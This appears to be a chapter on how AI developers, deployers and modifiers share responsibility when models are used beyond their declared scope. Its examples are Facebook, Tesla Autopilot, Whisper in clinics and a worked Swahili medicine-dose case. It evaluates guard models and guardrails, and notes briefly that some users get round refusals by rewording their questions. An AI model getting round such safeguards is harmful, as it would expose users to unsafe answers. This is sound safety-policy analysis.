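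Fick and Dave found another 31 widely spoken languages in use on Facebook without official support, with a total of at least 230 million speakers. One was Fijian. During Fiji's 2018 election, the supervisor of elections, Mohammed Saneem, had a staff member report racist posts to Facebook by email, with translations. Facebook said it had not asked for translations, and produced a letter in which he praised its help. But Saneem thought a company that lets people post in their language should also give them guidelines in that language. Facebook was also helping to expand internet access in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where it did not yet support widely used languages such as Luganda and Kituba.

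Nothing in the report suggests that Facebook withheld official support to avoid responsibility, but a law that attached duties to official support would have given it a reason to. Suppose a law required developers to test their safeguards only in supported languages. A developer could delete Swahili from its model card, leave the model answering in Swahili, and keep its Swahili-speaking users without paying for the tests that a competitor that honestly listed Swahili would have to run. Colorado's new AI law creates some of this incentive, because it ties a developer's duties to the uses the developer intended or contracted for.

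If a developer's duty depends on how its model is actually used, the developer can't reduce that duty by declaring a narrower scope. Facebook's policy on translating its rules took roughly this approach. The company considered whether a language had a "critical mass" of use and whether its speakers relied on Facebook for information, but it set no specific threshold.

Making developers responsible only for uses they know about could tempt them not to look for others. Complaints are a poor measure of harm, but developers could easily cite a lack of them to justify not looking. Facebook relied heavily on users to report bad posts, but its reporting tool was only in English, which made reporting hard for many people in Myanmar. Facebook's policy director for Africa said the continent had the world's lowest reporting rates and that many people there didn't know the rules existed. The duty should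 therefore cover what a developer could easily find out, as product liability law already does. For example, a developer that hosts its own model can easily count the languages in its logs.

### The Hand formula

Knowledge and control help show whether a developer owes any care, but not how much it should spend. Judge Learned Hand set out a rough method for deciding that in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), an American negligence case. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, hit a tanker's propeller and sank. The barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help, and two nearby tugs could have kept the barge afloat.

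Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was liable if

B < P × L

The risk varied with circumstances, such as an approaching storm or a crowded harbour. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking. But Hand wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", so he didn't expect the attendant to be there all the time.

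Expected harm is the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Few precautions prevent all of it, so a precaution's cost is best compared with the expected harm it would prevent. For AI, *Operational Agency* (2026) counts the cost of measures such as content filters and human oversight as B, the burden of precaution, and suggests that a system's own risk assessments could supply P and L. That seems doubtful for an unlisted language, since models' outputs about which languages they can handle are so inconsistent. Tests marked by native speakers would be much better evidence.

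Scholars disagree about whether the formula is a good account of negligence, but it is useful here because a developer who applies it has to state assumptions that others can check.

### Putting figures on the Swahili dose

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 0.5% of a model's Swahili-speaking users ask it one question about medicines each month, and 9% of the answers are unsafe. One in a hundred unsafe answers causes an injury that costs $100,000. Testing and repairing the model costs $5,000 a month and prevents half the harm. The table compares a language with 200,000 monthly users and one with 5,000.

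| Each month | 200,000 users | 5,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about medicines | 1,000 | 25 |
| Unsafe answers | 90 | 2.25 |
| Expected injuries | 0.9 | 0.0225 |
| Expected harm | $90,000 | $2,250 |
| Harm prevented by testing and repair | $45,000 | $1,125 |
| Cost of testing and repair | $5,000 | $5,000 |

The developer should do the work for the larger group, where it prevents harm worth nine times its cost, but for the smaller group it costs more than four times what it saves. The break-even point is about 22,000 users.

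The developer still has some duty when that test isn't met. Suppose a warning in the users' own language costs $200 a month and prevents a fifth of the harm. For 5,000 users, the prevented harm amounts to $450, more than the warning costs, so the developer owes them the warning even though it doesn't owe them full testing.

These results depend on uncertain inputs. The 9% is close to some of the unsafe-response rates measured earlier, but those rates were not measured on questions about doses. The least certain figure is probably the share of unsafe answers that injure someone. If it were one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, testing and repair would prevent only $4,500 of harm in the larger group, slightly less than they cost. A developer that relies on such a calculation should say where this figure came from.

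The formula has no separate term for a declaration of scope. If nobody reads the model card, 1,000 people still ask and the expected harm remains $90,000. If a clear notice led 400 of them to ask a pharmacist instead, and they came to no harm, the expected harm would fall to $54,000. Testing and repair would then prevent $27,000 of harm, far more than they cost, so in this case the developer would still have to test and repair the model.

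### Small languages and fairness

The expected harm is 45 cents per user per month in both groups, so speakers of the smaller language get less protection only because there are fewer of them.

Part of this unfairness comes from counting each language separately. Safety training in one language can carry over to others, as the earlier tests showed, so one piece of work can protect several groups. If the same $5,000 of work covered five languages with 5,000 users each, it would prevent $5,625 of harm and pass.

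Measuring harm in money creates another problem. If the developer values an injury by lost earnings, the same liver damage counts for less in a poor country than in a rich one, so the formula requires less care for users in the poor country. The formula also doesn't account for the fact that the developer keeps the savings while the users bear the injuries.

Small groups fare better under the UN principles that BSR applied in Myanmar. BSR judged severity by how many people a harm could affect, how serious it was, and whether any remedy could put the victim back where they were before. The number of people affected helps decide which problems a company tackles first, but the company should eventually address them all. Permanent liver damage would rank high for seriousness and irreversibility even if it were rare. The principles also rest on a list of human rights that everyone holds, whatever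 language they speak.

This approach is less useful for budgeting. One person BSR interviewed doubted that Facebook could moderate content to the same standard in the more than 150 countries where people use it. BSR suggested setting priorities by the severity of local risks, the company's market share and its influence over the problem. A developer could similarly treat the Hand formula as a minimum and do more for small groups facing grave, permanent harm with few other sources of help. In the example, full testing for the 5,000 users each month costs $3,875 more than the harm it prevents, or about 78 cents per user. A large company could easily afford that for a few such languages, but a small organisation giving its model away might not be able to.

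## Choosing between blocking, warning and extending safeguards

A developer that owes some care to people outside its declared scope can do anything from adding a line to the model card to retraining the model. Stronger measures generally protect more people but cost more, and blocking also takes a useful tool away from people who would have come to no harm. For a widely used language outside that scope, it is usually best to block only the dangerous answers at first and extend the safeguards as soon as possible.

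### Saying nothing

Saying nothing about out-of-scope use takes no work and leaves the model available to everyone. That is reasonable if the developer has tested the use and found it safe, or if the worst likely result is minor, such as a badly written poem. Otherwise it protects nobody, and the developer can't rely on the model to refuse, since models rarely decline requests in languages they handle badly. Developers tend to learn of these failures late, through complaints, news reports or a lawsuit.

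### Warning in the documents

A warning in a model card or manual takes almost no effort to write and helps a deployer choose a suitable model. It does little for users, most of whom never open the document. The best-documented example of this comes from driver assistance.

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. In the manual for the 2019 Model S, Tesla described the steering feature as "intended for use only on highways and limited-access roads" and told drivers not to use it where there might be pedestrians. Drivers could still activate it on an ordinary two-lane road.

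George McGee was using Autopilot on such a road in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone. While he reached for it, the car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into a couple standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had never looked at the manual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

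A developer can spot this kind of failure in its usage data, because people keep using the product where the document tells them not to.

### Warning in the product

A warning on the screen reaches the person at risk. In a chat app, it could be a sentence above the answer in the user's language. The developer has to pay for a good translation and accept that the warning will discourage some people from using correct answers.

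The wording of a warning matters. Whenever a driver switched on Tesla's steering feature, the display showed a message to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Judge Beth Bloom, who heard the case over the Key Largo crash, found these messages closer to instructions than warnings because they did not mention the risk of injury or death. By that standard, "Swahili is not fully supported" is a weak warning. If the developer's tests supported it, a proper warning would be "This app often gets medicine doses wrong in Swahili, and a wrong dose can kill."

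Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn people about driving while distracted, because the danger is obvious. Bloom replied that the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision, which a reasonable person might not find obvious. Few users would guess that a chatbot makes many more mistakes in their language than in English, even though developers like to say that everyone knows chatbots make mistakes.

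Even a clear warning may not change what people do. In the three months McGee owned the car, it recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. A notice above every Swahili answer, including recipes and football scores, would probably become just as easy to ignore. It is better to show the notice only with risky answers and then check whether it changes what people do.

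### A limit the car could have enforced

An automated driving feature's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. These can include the type of road, the weather and the speed. After a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, the US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2017 that he had been able to use Autopilot on roads for which Tesla did not intend it.

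The NTSB recommended that carmakers build in safeguards to confine such features to the conditions they were designed for. Its chairman said satellite mapping should make this possible, KQED reported. Tesla could already do this, because its cars used satellite positioning, road data and cameras to work out what kind of road they were on. After the 2016 crash, the company used road type to adjust the timing of its hands-off alerts, but not to decide whether Autopilot would switch on.

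Tesla said publicly that Autopilot improved safety overall. It did not respond to the NTSB's report, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. In court, Tesla argued that at this level of automation the driver is responsible for deciding when to use the feature. Off highways, the car McGee drove limited Autopilot to 45 miles an hour, but he could override the limit with the accelerator. Tesla's expert admitted that the company could have confined Autopilot to its intended roads and chose not to.

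In December 2023, Tesla began a voluntary recall after the road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that Autopilot did not do enough to ensure that drivers paid attention and used it appropriately. Tesla still did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA opened a second investigation into whether the recall was adequate, noting 20 crashes since the recall.

In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla 33% to blame for the Key Largo crash and told it to pay about $243 million (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)*, 2025). The award consisted of $19.5 million in compensation for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million in compensation for Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026).

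Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the company in its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), arguing that road limits of this kind were not standard in 2019, that ordinary buyers did not expect them, and that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering a new safety feature without adding several others. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to about $128 million, three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The Chamber's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending, and the court appears not to have ruled since.

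Besides objecting to the missing road limit, the plaintiffs said the car should have had a camera to monitor the driver and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane, and they called its warnings inadequate. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* takes the verdict as a sign that the jury accepted the arguments about the operational design domain and driver attention. But nobody can tell how much of the 33% was for the missing limit. The plaintiffs' experts also conceded that such a limit would not have stopped McGee from accelerating, and that he might have been distracted by his phone anyway.

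Even so, Tesla's written limit counted against the company, because it could have kept Autopilot off the roads the manual excluded. A developer is in a similar position if it lists the languages its model supports and can detect others, but lets the model answer in them anyway.

The injured people in this case were bystanders. Marquette points out that a driver who was two-thirds to blame would have recovered no damages in most states. Someone who ignores a clear warning and takes a wrong dose might therefore do much worse in court than a child she gives the same dose.

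### Where the comparison with cars weakens

A developer that excludes medical advice has a much harder boundary to enforce than Tesla had. Tesla could look up a road's type on a map, but a developer often can't tell a user's purpose from the question. A parent, a nurse, a novelist and a poisoner could all ask how many tablets would be dangerous for a child.

Language falls somewhere in between. Software can usually recognise a full paragraph of Swahili, but people sometimes mix languages. The message "Mtoto wangu ana fever, nimpe Panadol ngapi?", which asks how much Panadol to give a child with a fever, is mostly Swahili but includes an English word and a brand name. A filter that classes it as English will let it through, while one that blocks any Swahili will also stop an English speaker from asking what a Swahili phrase means. Spelling causes similar trouble, as the poor results for Hindi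 in Latin letters showed.

When Autopilot switches off, the driver can still drive the car, but when a model refuses to respond in someone's language, that person may have no other source of help.

### Refusing or redirecting

A refusal withholds the answer, while a redirection also suggests where else to get help, such as a pharmacist or a poison helpline. A developer can train the model to do either or use a filter. The model must refuse or redirect in good Swahili, and any service it suggests must exist where the user lives.

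How much users lose depends on how much the developer blocks. Blocking a whole language also removes help with letters, homework and translation, most of which carries little risk. People who also speak English can switch to it and may even get better answers, but those who speak only the blocked language lose all of the model's help, and they probably have the fewest alternatives.

It is harder to establish where people go after a refusal. They may consult a qualified person, or they may rely on a relative's guess, a rumour on social media or a worse chatbot. The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a study for Mozilla.ai by Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani, who say refugees ask general chatbots sensitive questions that they hesitate to ask even the chatbots humanitarian organisations built for them. This suggests that people who are refused will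 not necessarily turn to the service the developer would have chosen for them, but it doesn't show how many end up worse off.

Some users get round refusals by rewording their questions, while others get no answer to harmless ones. Developers can find both problems by having native speakers read a sample of conversations. Automatic counts can misclassify incompetence as safety, as the Yoruba results showed, and *AfriGuard*, an October 2026 study of ten African languages, found the same pattern.

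### Limiting access

A developer can also restrict who uses all or part of the model. It might check ages, offer a feature only in certain countries, or reserve medical answers in Swahili for clinics where a nurse reviews them. Checking users costs money and intrudes on their privacy, and the restriction shuts out people who would have used the model safely. The restriction fails when people lie about their age, share accounts or disguise their location. Signs of this are often in the logs, such as a user who claimed to be an adult but mentions being in eighth grade.

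Suspending users makes most sense when their repeated behavior causes the danger. One of the plaintiffs' experts in the Tesla case thought the remedy in the 2023 recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because McGee would have lost access to Autopilot that day. But suspending a Swahili speaker who asked an honest question would punish her for the model's weakness.

### Extending safeguards to the use

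The strongest measure is to make the model safe in the new language or field. The developer collects realistic questions and suitable answers, has native speakers check both, trains the model on the result and tests it again. It can also add a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that screens questions and answers. This costs more than a warning but, unlike blocking, lets users keep using the tool.

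Guard models also have limited scopes. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) sorts content into 23 categories of risk in English, Spanish, Mandarin, German, French, Hindi, Japanese, Arabic and Thai. Its scores on five tests range from 67 to 95 out of 100. A developer that relied on it for Swahili would be using it outside its declared scope. But developers can extend a model's scope. NVIDIA built the guard on Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta supports in eight languages, and added three others, Mandarin, Japanese and Arabic, partly by training on examples translated from English.

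Existing guard models perform poorly in African languages. *AfriGuard* tested how well guard models could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. Nearly half of the models scored 53.1% or less on F1, a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. About half the prompts were unsafe, so guessing would score around 50%. Meta's Llama Guard models tended to miss harmful prompts, while most of the others were more likely to flag harmless ones. A developer that installs a guard model without testing it in the relevant language might therefore add little protection or block many ordinary questions.

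The same study shows that developers can improve safeguards with modest resources. The researchers trained a guard model with only 270 million parameters that performed about as well as models up to 30 times its size. Their main Swahili training set had just 960 prompts, though they also used a larger synthetic set. They retrained some chat models too. One of them, Tiny Aya Earth, improved from 75.5% to 86.8% at recognising unsafe prompts in the African languages. Another, AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, improved mainly in English after the same kind of training, so developers need to retest each language.

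As in the earlier tests, the best commercial models did almost as well in the African languages as in English. On handling risk, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. Another OpenAI model did the scoring and may have been biased towards Luna, but bias alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the two models.

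A guardrail's judgment can also depend on the language of its policy, which ideally would make no difference. Pakzad and Nissani asked three chat models 30 questions about asylum in English and Farsi, then had three guardrails check the answers against the same policy written in each language. One guardrail, Glider, gave scores that differed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 36% to 53% of cases, depending on the chat model. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases.

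The third guardrail, FlowJudge, hardly ever changed its score, but it was consistently lenient. Averaged over the three chat models, it scored Farsi answers about 0.8 points higher than a human did, and English answers about 0.4 points higher. The study is small and only one person scored the answers, but it suggests that developers need to test the guardrail's instructions in each language as well as the model's answers.

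Its most useful example for concerns about wrong doses is a question from an Iranian in Milan about how long he had to appeal against a rejected asylum claim. The chat models gave periods of around 15 and 30 days, and their English and Farsi answers did not always agree. FlowJudge still rated answers as factual and fully compliant, although it could not look up the law. A guard model could likewise pass a wrong dose if the answer is polite and fluent and ends with advice to see a doctor. It can detect that an answer contains a dose, but confirming that the dose is right requires someone with medical knowledge or a reliable reference.

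### When usage should change the declared scope

A scope set at release soon goes out of date. Tesla had recorded all of McGee's strikeouts but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. To avoid the same mistake, a developer should decide in advance which signals will trigger a review and who must act on them.

| Signal | What it may mean | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Steady or growing use in an unlisted language | People have come to rely on the model there | Test the language and publish the results |
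| Many questions on one dangerous subject | A general test of the language is too broad | Test that subject separately |
| Users carry on as before after a warning | The warning is not working | Rewrite it or start redirecting |
| Users reword a question or switch languages after a refusal | The block stops ordinary questions, or people are getting round it | Have native speakers read a sample |
| A new version of the model is more fluent | Old results no longer apply, and use may grow | Retest before release |

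The thresholds should depend on the possible harm. A hundred Swahili questions a month about medication doses justify a review sooner than 10,000 requests for song lyrics. Software can count conversations by language and subject, and staff can then read a small sample with identifying details removed, rather than every conversation. The counts will miss some messages that mix languages.

A developer that releases open weights has no logs from other people's machines. It can still look for fine-tuned Swahili versions on model-sharing sites, and for questions from builders and published tests. This evidence is much less precise than logs, so the developer should do more of its testing before release.

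A review can lead the developer to add a language to its list, or to restrict some answers in it.

### A measure for the Swahili dose

Suppose the developer hosts the model itself, has many Swahili-speaking users and now knows that the model often gets doses wrong in Swahili. The developer should immediately block the model from calculating doses in Swahili, but keep it available for other uses in that language.

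The model would show text checked by a pharmacist and a fluent Swahili speaker instead of its own answer. For the medicines people ask about most, this text could give the standard doses, the daily maximum and the signs of an overdose. For anything else, the user would see a warning that the model often gets doses wrong in Swahili, and a referral to a pharmacist, clinic or emergency service in her country. The filter should look for a medicine combined with a question about quantity, in any mixture of languages. It will sometimes catch a harmless English question, but that mistake matters little because the user still gets a checked answer.

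A warning alone would be cheaper, but it leaves the wrong dose on the screen, and a worried parent with no pharmacist nearby may well act on it. Blocking Swahili altogether would prevent the wrong doses, but it would be far too broad. In the earlier worked example, it would shut out 200,000 users a month to deal with 1,000 questions about medicines.

The checked text will not cover every medicine, or a patient with kidney disease, so some people will not get an answer that would have been right. The developer should treat the restriction as temporary and set a date for retraining and retesting the model. The run of about 300 correct dosing answers described earlier would be a reasonable standard for lifting the restriction. Until then, the developer should check sampled conversations for doses the model still gives and for users who switch to English after being redirected.

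For a language with only 5,000 users, full retraining might cost too much to justify. The developer could still translate the checked text and the warning, because it has already paid the pharmacist to write them.

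## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer and modifier

A developer that hosts its own model can block wrong doses itself. If a clinic runs a downloaded copy, or another company retrained the model before the clinic got it, someone else may be better placed to do that work. Four questions help to divide it, and they are best asked in this order:

1. Who chose the out-of-scope use?
2. Who knew about it, or could easily have found out?
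3. Who could have tested it, made it safer or stopped it?
4. Who told whom about the danger, and did the message arrive?

The first question is who chose the use, because that party usually knows most about the people it will affect. The answer rarely settles who is responsible, since a company can choose a use without knowing that the model is bad at it. The question of warnings comes last because a warning shifts responsibility only to someone who received it and could act on it. Several parties can be responsible for the same failure, so a good answer from one doesn't clear the others.

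### Whisper in the consulting room

OpenAI released Whisper, its speech-to-text model, in September 2022, and offers it both as a hosted service and as a download open to anyone. Hugging Face's *whisper-large-v3*, the card for the large-v3 version, reproduces parts of OpenAI's original card, including advice against use in "high-risk domains like decision-making contexts". It also strongly recommends that users test the model in their own field before deploying it, and warns that the output may include words nobody spoke.

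Hospitals used Whisper anyway. *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say*, an Associated Press investigation (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), reports that by October 2024 more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using a Whisper-based tool from a company called Nabla. The tool had transcribed and summarised an estimated 7 million consultations. Nabla could argue that writing up a visit is not a decision, but doctors base later decisions on the notes.

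Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, had already measured how often OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper invented text. They used 13,140 short clips from interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Invented text tended to change from one run to the next, so they ran the clips through Whisper in both April and May 2023 and checked by hand the passages that differed. Whisper had added invented phrases or sentences to 187 clips, or 1.4%. Of the transcriptions with invented text, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, false details about someone's health or a fake web link. For example, one speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that he had killed a number of people.

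The true rate was probably higher, because the method missed any invented text that was the same both times. Whisper invented text more often for speakers with aphasia (1.7% of clips, against 1.2% for other speakers), apparently because they pause for longer and Whisper tends to fill silence with text.

The figure of about 1% is a rate per clip, not per visit, and the clips averaged only ten seconds. If a 15-minute consultation behaved like 90 such clips, each with an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, the chance of at least one invention would be about 60%. This calculation is only illustrative, because real consultations will differ from these interviews and Nabla had modified the model.

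The researchers also tried the 187 clips on services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI, and found no comparable invented text. The comparison is biased in favor of those services because the researchers had chosen clips on which Whisper failed, but it is still decent evidence that the fault was avoidable.

### What Nabla did about it

Nabla (2024) replied that it had spent three years and $5 million collecting and annotating 7,000 hours of medical audio, which it used to train its own model on top of Whisper. Its software splits each draft note into single facts and uses a language model to check them against the transcript and the patient's context. The clinician reviews the note soon after the visit. In a follow-up test, Nabla ran the study's 187 clips through its model, and human reviewers found no invented text.

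This is much more than most deployers do, and it is roughly what OpenAI's card asked for. But the test has the same weakness as the comparison with the rival services. It shows that Nabla's model avoids Whisper's known failures, but not how often it makes new ones. Running all 13,140 clips, or a sample of real consultations, would have been more informative. Checking a note against the transcript also can't catch a sentence the speech model invented, because that sentence is already in the transcript.

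The remaining check is the clinician's memory. Nabla's chief technology officer told the Associated Press that the tool erased the original audio for "data safety reasons". Nabla said it kept recordings only if the clinician opted in, the employer's policy allowed it and the patient consented, because storing them all would raise worse privacy problems. That concern is fair, but erasing the audio weakens Nabla's statement that users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue, because a clinician who doesn't notice an invented sentence on the day has no recording to check it against later.

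Nabla and the hospitals chose to use Whisper for clinical notes. OpenAI and Nabla both knew that Whisper invented text. OpenAI could have worked on the fault before release but could not withdraw copies afterwards, while Nabla could retrain the model and decide what happened to the audio. OpenAI warned builders and Nabla reminded clinicians to check their notes, but neither company describes a warning to patients. Nabla therefore seems to bear most of the responsibility for the hospital tool, and OpenAI some of it, because the fault began in OpenAI's model. The Associated Press did not report an injury traced to one of Nabla's notes, though confidentiality would make such an injury hard to find. Hilke Schellmann, one of the two AP reporters, also co-wrote the study "Careless Whisper", so the article and the study are not fully independent.

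### What has changed since 2024

OpenAI had improved its hosted version before the hospital story broke. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text.

The downloadable version still has the problem, at least on recordings without speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 40.3% of such clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.88% on a different test set. The researchers cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity as it runs, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. These tests are far harsher than a conversation with pauses, so the figures don't show how often the problem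 would occur in a hospital visit. But the reduction shows that outsiders can substantially reduce the problem without OpenAI's help.

*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that a defect in Whisper can also spread to other models, because developers trained Distil-Whisper and Kotoba-Whisper on transcripts that Whisper had produced. Meanwhile, HLTH (2026) reported in July that Nabla had rebuilt its speech software for a new dictation app.

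### When a new purpose makes a new provider

Under the EU's AI Act, a company can take on the developer's duties just by changing what an AI system is used for. According to Article 25, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider if it changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes the system high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one that remains high-risk.

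In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) describes a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider because it has given the system a high-risk purpose, even though it has not altered the model. It is less clear whether a company becomes the provider if it gives all its staff a general assistant and some people in human resources use it to summarise CVs. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. The difficulty he describes is real, although his paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft.

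Software agents, which plan and act with little supervision, are a harder case. Schnurr imagines one that starts doing high-risk work inside a company although nobody deployed it for that purpose. Article 25 assumes that somebody chose the purpose. If nobody did, responsibility has to be decided using the other three questions, which point towards whoever gave the agent its access and could have limited it.

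Once a new provider takes over, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must still cooperate closely with the new one. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) summarises this duty as supplying the necessary information, along with the technical access and other help that the new provider can reasonably expect and needs in order to comply.

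As adopted in 2024, Article 25(2) exempts a first provider from handing over the documentation if it has "clearly specified" that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This is one of the few places where a declaration directly reduces a developer's obligations. Advice against high-risk use, like that in Whisper's card, is probably not a clear enough prohibition, and leaving Swahili off a list of languages certainly isn't. Unfortunately, the exemption also means that a company that ignores the prohibition gets less of the information it needs to make its system safe.

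Article 25(4) also requires a company that supplies a model, tool or service for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source parts are exempt, unless the part is a general-purpose model.

All of this applies only if the system is high-risk, and a tool that only writes up consultations may not be. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the guidelines the Commission has promised on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. The Commission does not appear to have published a draft of either by early December 2026, so companies are dividing these duties without official advice on borderline cases.

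### When retraining makes a new model

Separate rules determine who counts as the provider of a general-purpose model, as opposed to a system built on one. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the act leaves open how much someone must change a model before it counts as a new one. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) propose that a modifier becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

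For a model of a given size, training compute grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text. Someone who retrains the whole model would therefore need about a third as much text as the original developer used, which for a large model means trillions of words. Hardly anyone who adapts a model for a clinic or a language will use that much. The European Commission says the few who do have to document only their changes and new training data, though it notes that its guidelines are not binding.

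The threshold is easy to check, but it measures the amount of training, not the danger of the resulting model. A short round of training can remove a model's refusals or make it fluent in a language in which nobody has tested its medical answers. In either case, the modifier would have no obligations under the rules for general-purpose models, though it could still be the provider of a high-risk system or face a product liability claim.

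### Hosted and downloaded models

OpenAI offers Whisper both as a hosted service and as a downloadable model, so it shows how the two kinds of release differ. Users of the hosted service got the late-2023 improvements automatically. A hospital supplier with an older downloaded copy kept the fault until it installed a new version or fixed its own copy. OpenAI could count the customers of its hosted service and cut them off, but it acknowledged in the model card that it cannot restrict a released model to "intended" uses.

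Developers can reasonably argue that they owe less for a model they cannot supervise, because the people who download it can test and change it. Nabla could retrain Whisper because OpenAI had released the model's parameters. If OpenAI had been responsible for every hospital's use of Whisper, it might not have released them, and a supplier as careful as Nabla would have had less to work with.

The opposing argument is that a developer has more reason to look for mistakes before release because it can't fix them later. In Hand formula terms, a repair made before release costs the developer once and prevents harm in every copy of the model and in other models trained on its output. After release, each deployer has to find and pay for the repair separately, and many won't.

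The two sides are mostly talking about different periods, before and after release. After release, a developer can't owe supervision it has no means of providing, but it can still publish a corrected version, update the model card and alert the builders it knows about. Before release, it controls everything, so it should test the uses it can foresee and hold back or repair a version that fails badly. On that view, OpenAI did well to admit that Whisper invents text, but if a practical fix was available at the time, it would need a good explanation for releasing a model that writes sentences when the audio is silent.

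A downloaded model's documents also matter more, because they may be the developer's only contact with deployers. They don't always reach deployers intact. Microsoft's catalogue entry *openai-whisper-large* states that Whisper "should be used with caution in high-risk domains", which a hospital could read as permission, whereas OpenAI advised against such use. A developer should put its most serious warnings where distributors will copy them in full.

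Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission explains that providers of free and open-source general-purpose models may be exempt from giving documentation to the companies that build on them, unless the model poses systemic risk. The provider must publish the parameters and information about the model's architecture and use, but the parameters don't show how often the model gets doses wrong in Swahili.

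### What a contract can move

Companies can divide much of the responsibility by contract. A contract can require the deployer to test the model in each language it offers, require the developer to share its own test results, and specify who monitors complaints and who pays if something goes wrong. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system can agree with the original provider that the provider will keep its duties. The article has no such clause for a company that changes the system's purpose.

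Contracts are particularly useful for updates. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to set its alarms on the ward. When the first supplier improves its model, the scores shift and the alarms become less reliable, although nobody has changed the alarm system. Neither supplier has necessarily made a substantial modification as the act defines it. Contractual duties to announce updates and to retest the connected system would cover such cases.

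NVIDIA, which also distributes Whisper, tells people that by downloading a model "you assume the risk of any harm" from its output. That may settle liability between NVIDIA and a hospital supplier, but an injured patient who downloaded nothing never agreed to this term. Even a customer who accepted such a term could often still sue over a physical injury, as the earlier discussion of product liability showed.

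Under the American Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in fitting it into a product whose design proved defective. A speech model that invents sentences is arguably defective in itself. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it also counts as a manufacturer. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them.

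Suppose a court awards a patient €100,000 against both a developer and a clinic, and the clinic has agreed to indemnify the developer. The patient can collect the full amount from the developer, which must then recover it from the clinic. If the clinic is insolvent, the developer bears the loss. An indemnity from a small deployer is therefore worth little without insurance, and a developer that relies on such an indemnity still has a financial reason to make its model safe.

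### The Swahili dose, with a clinic and without

The answers to the four questions change a good deal depending on how the Swahili speaker reached the model.

| Question | A clinic's messaging line, on a downloaded copy | The developer's own app |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the use? | The clinic, by offering dosing advice to Swahili-speaking patients | The user asked, but the developer offered an app that answers in Swahili |
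| Who knew? | The clinic knew; the developer could expect such uses in general | The developer, from its logs |
| Who could test or stop it? | The clinic at any time; the developer only before release | The developer at any time |
| Who told whom? | The developer published a card without Swahili on it; the patient got no warning | The same card, which the user never saw |

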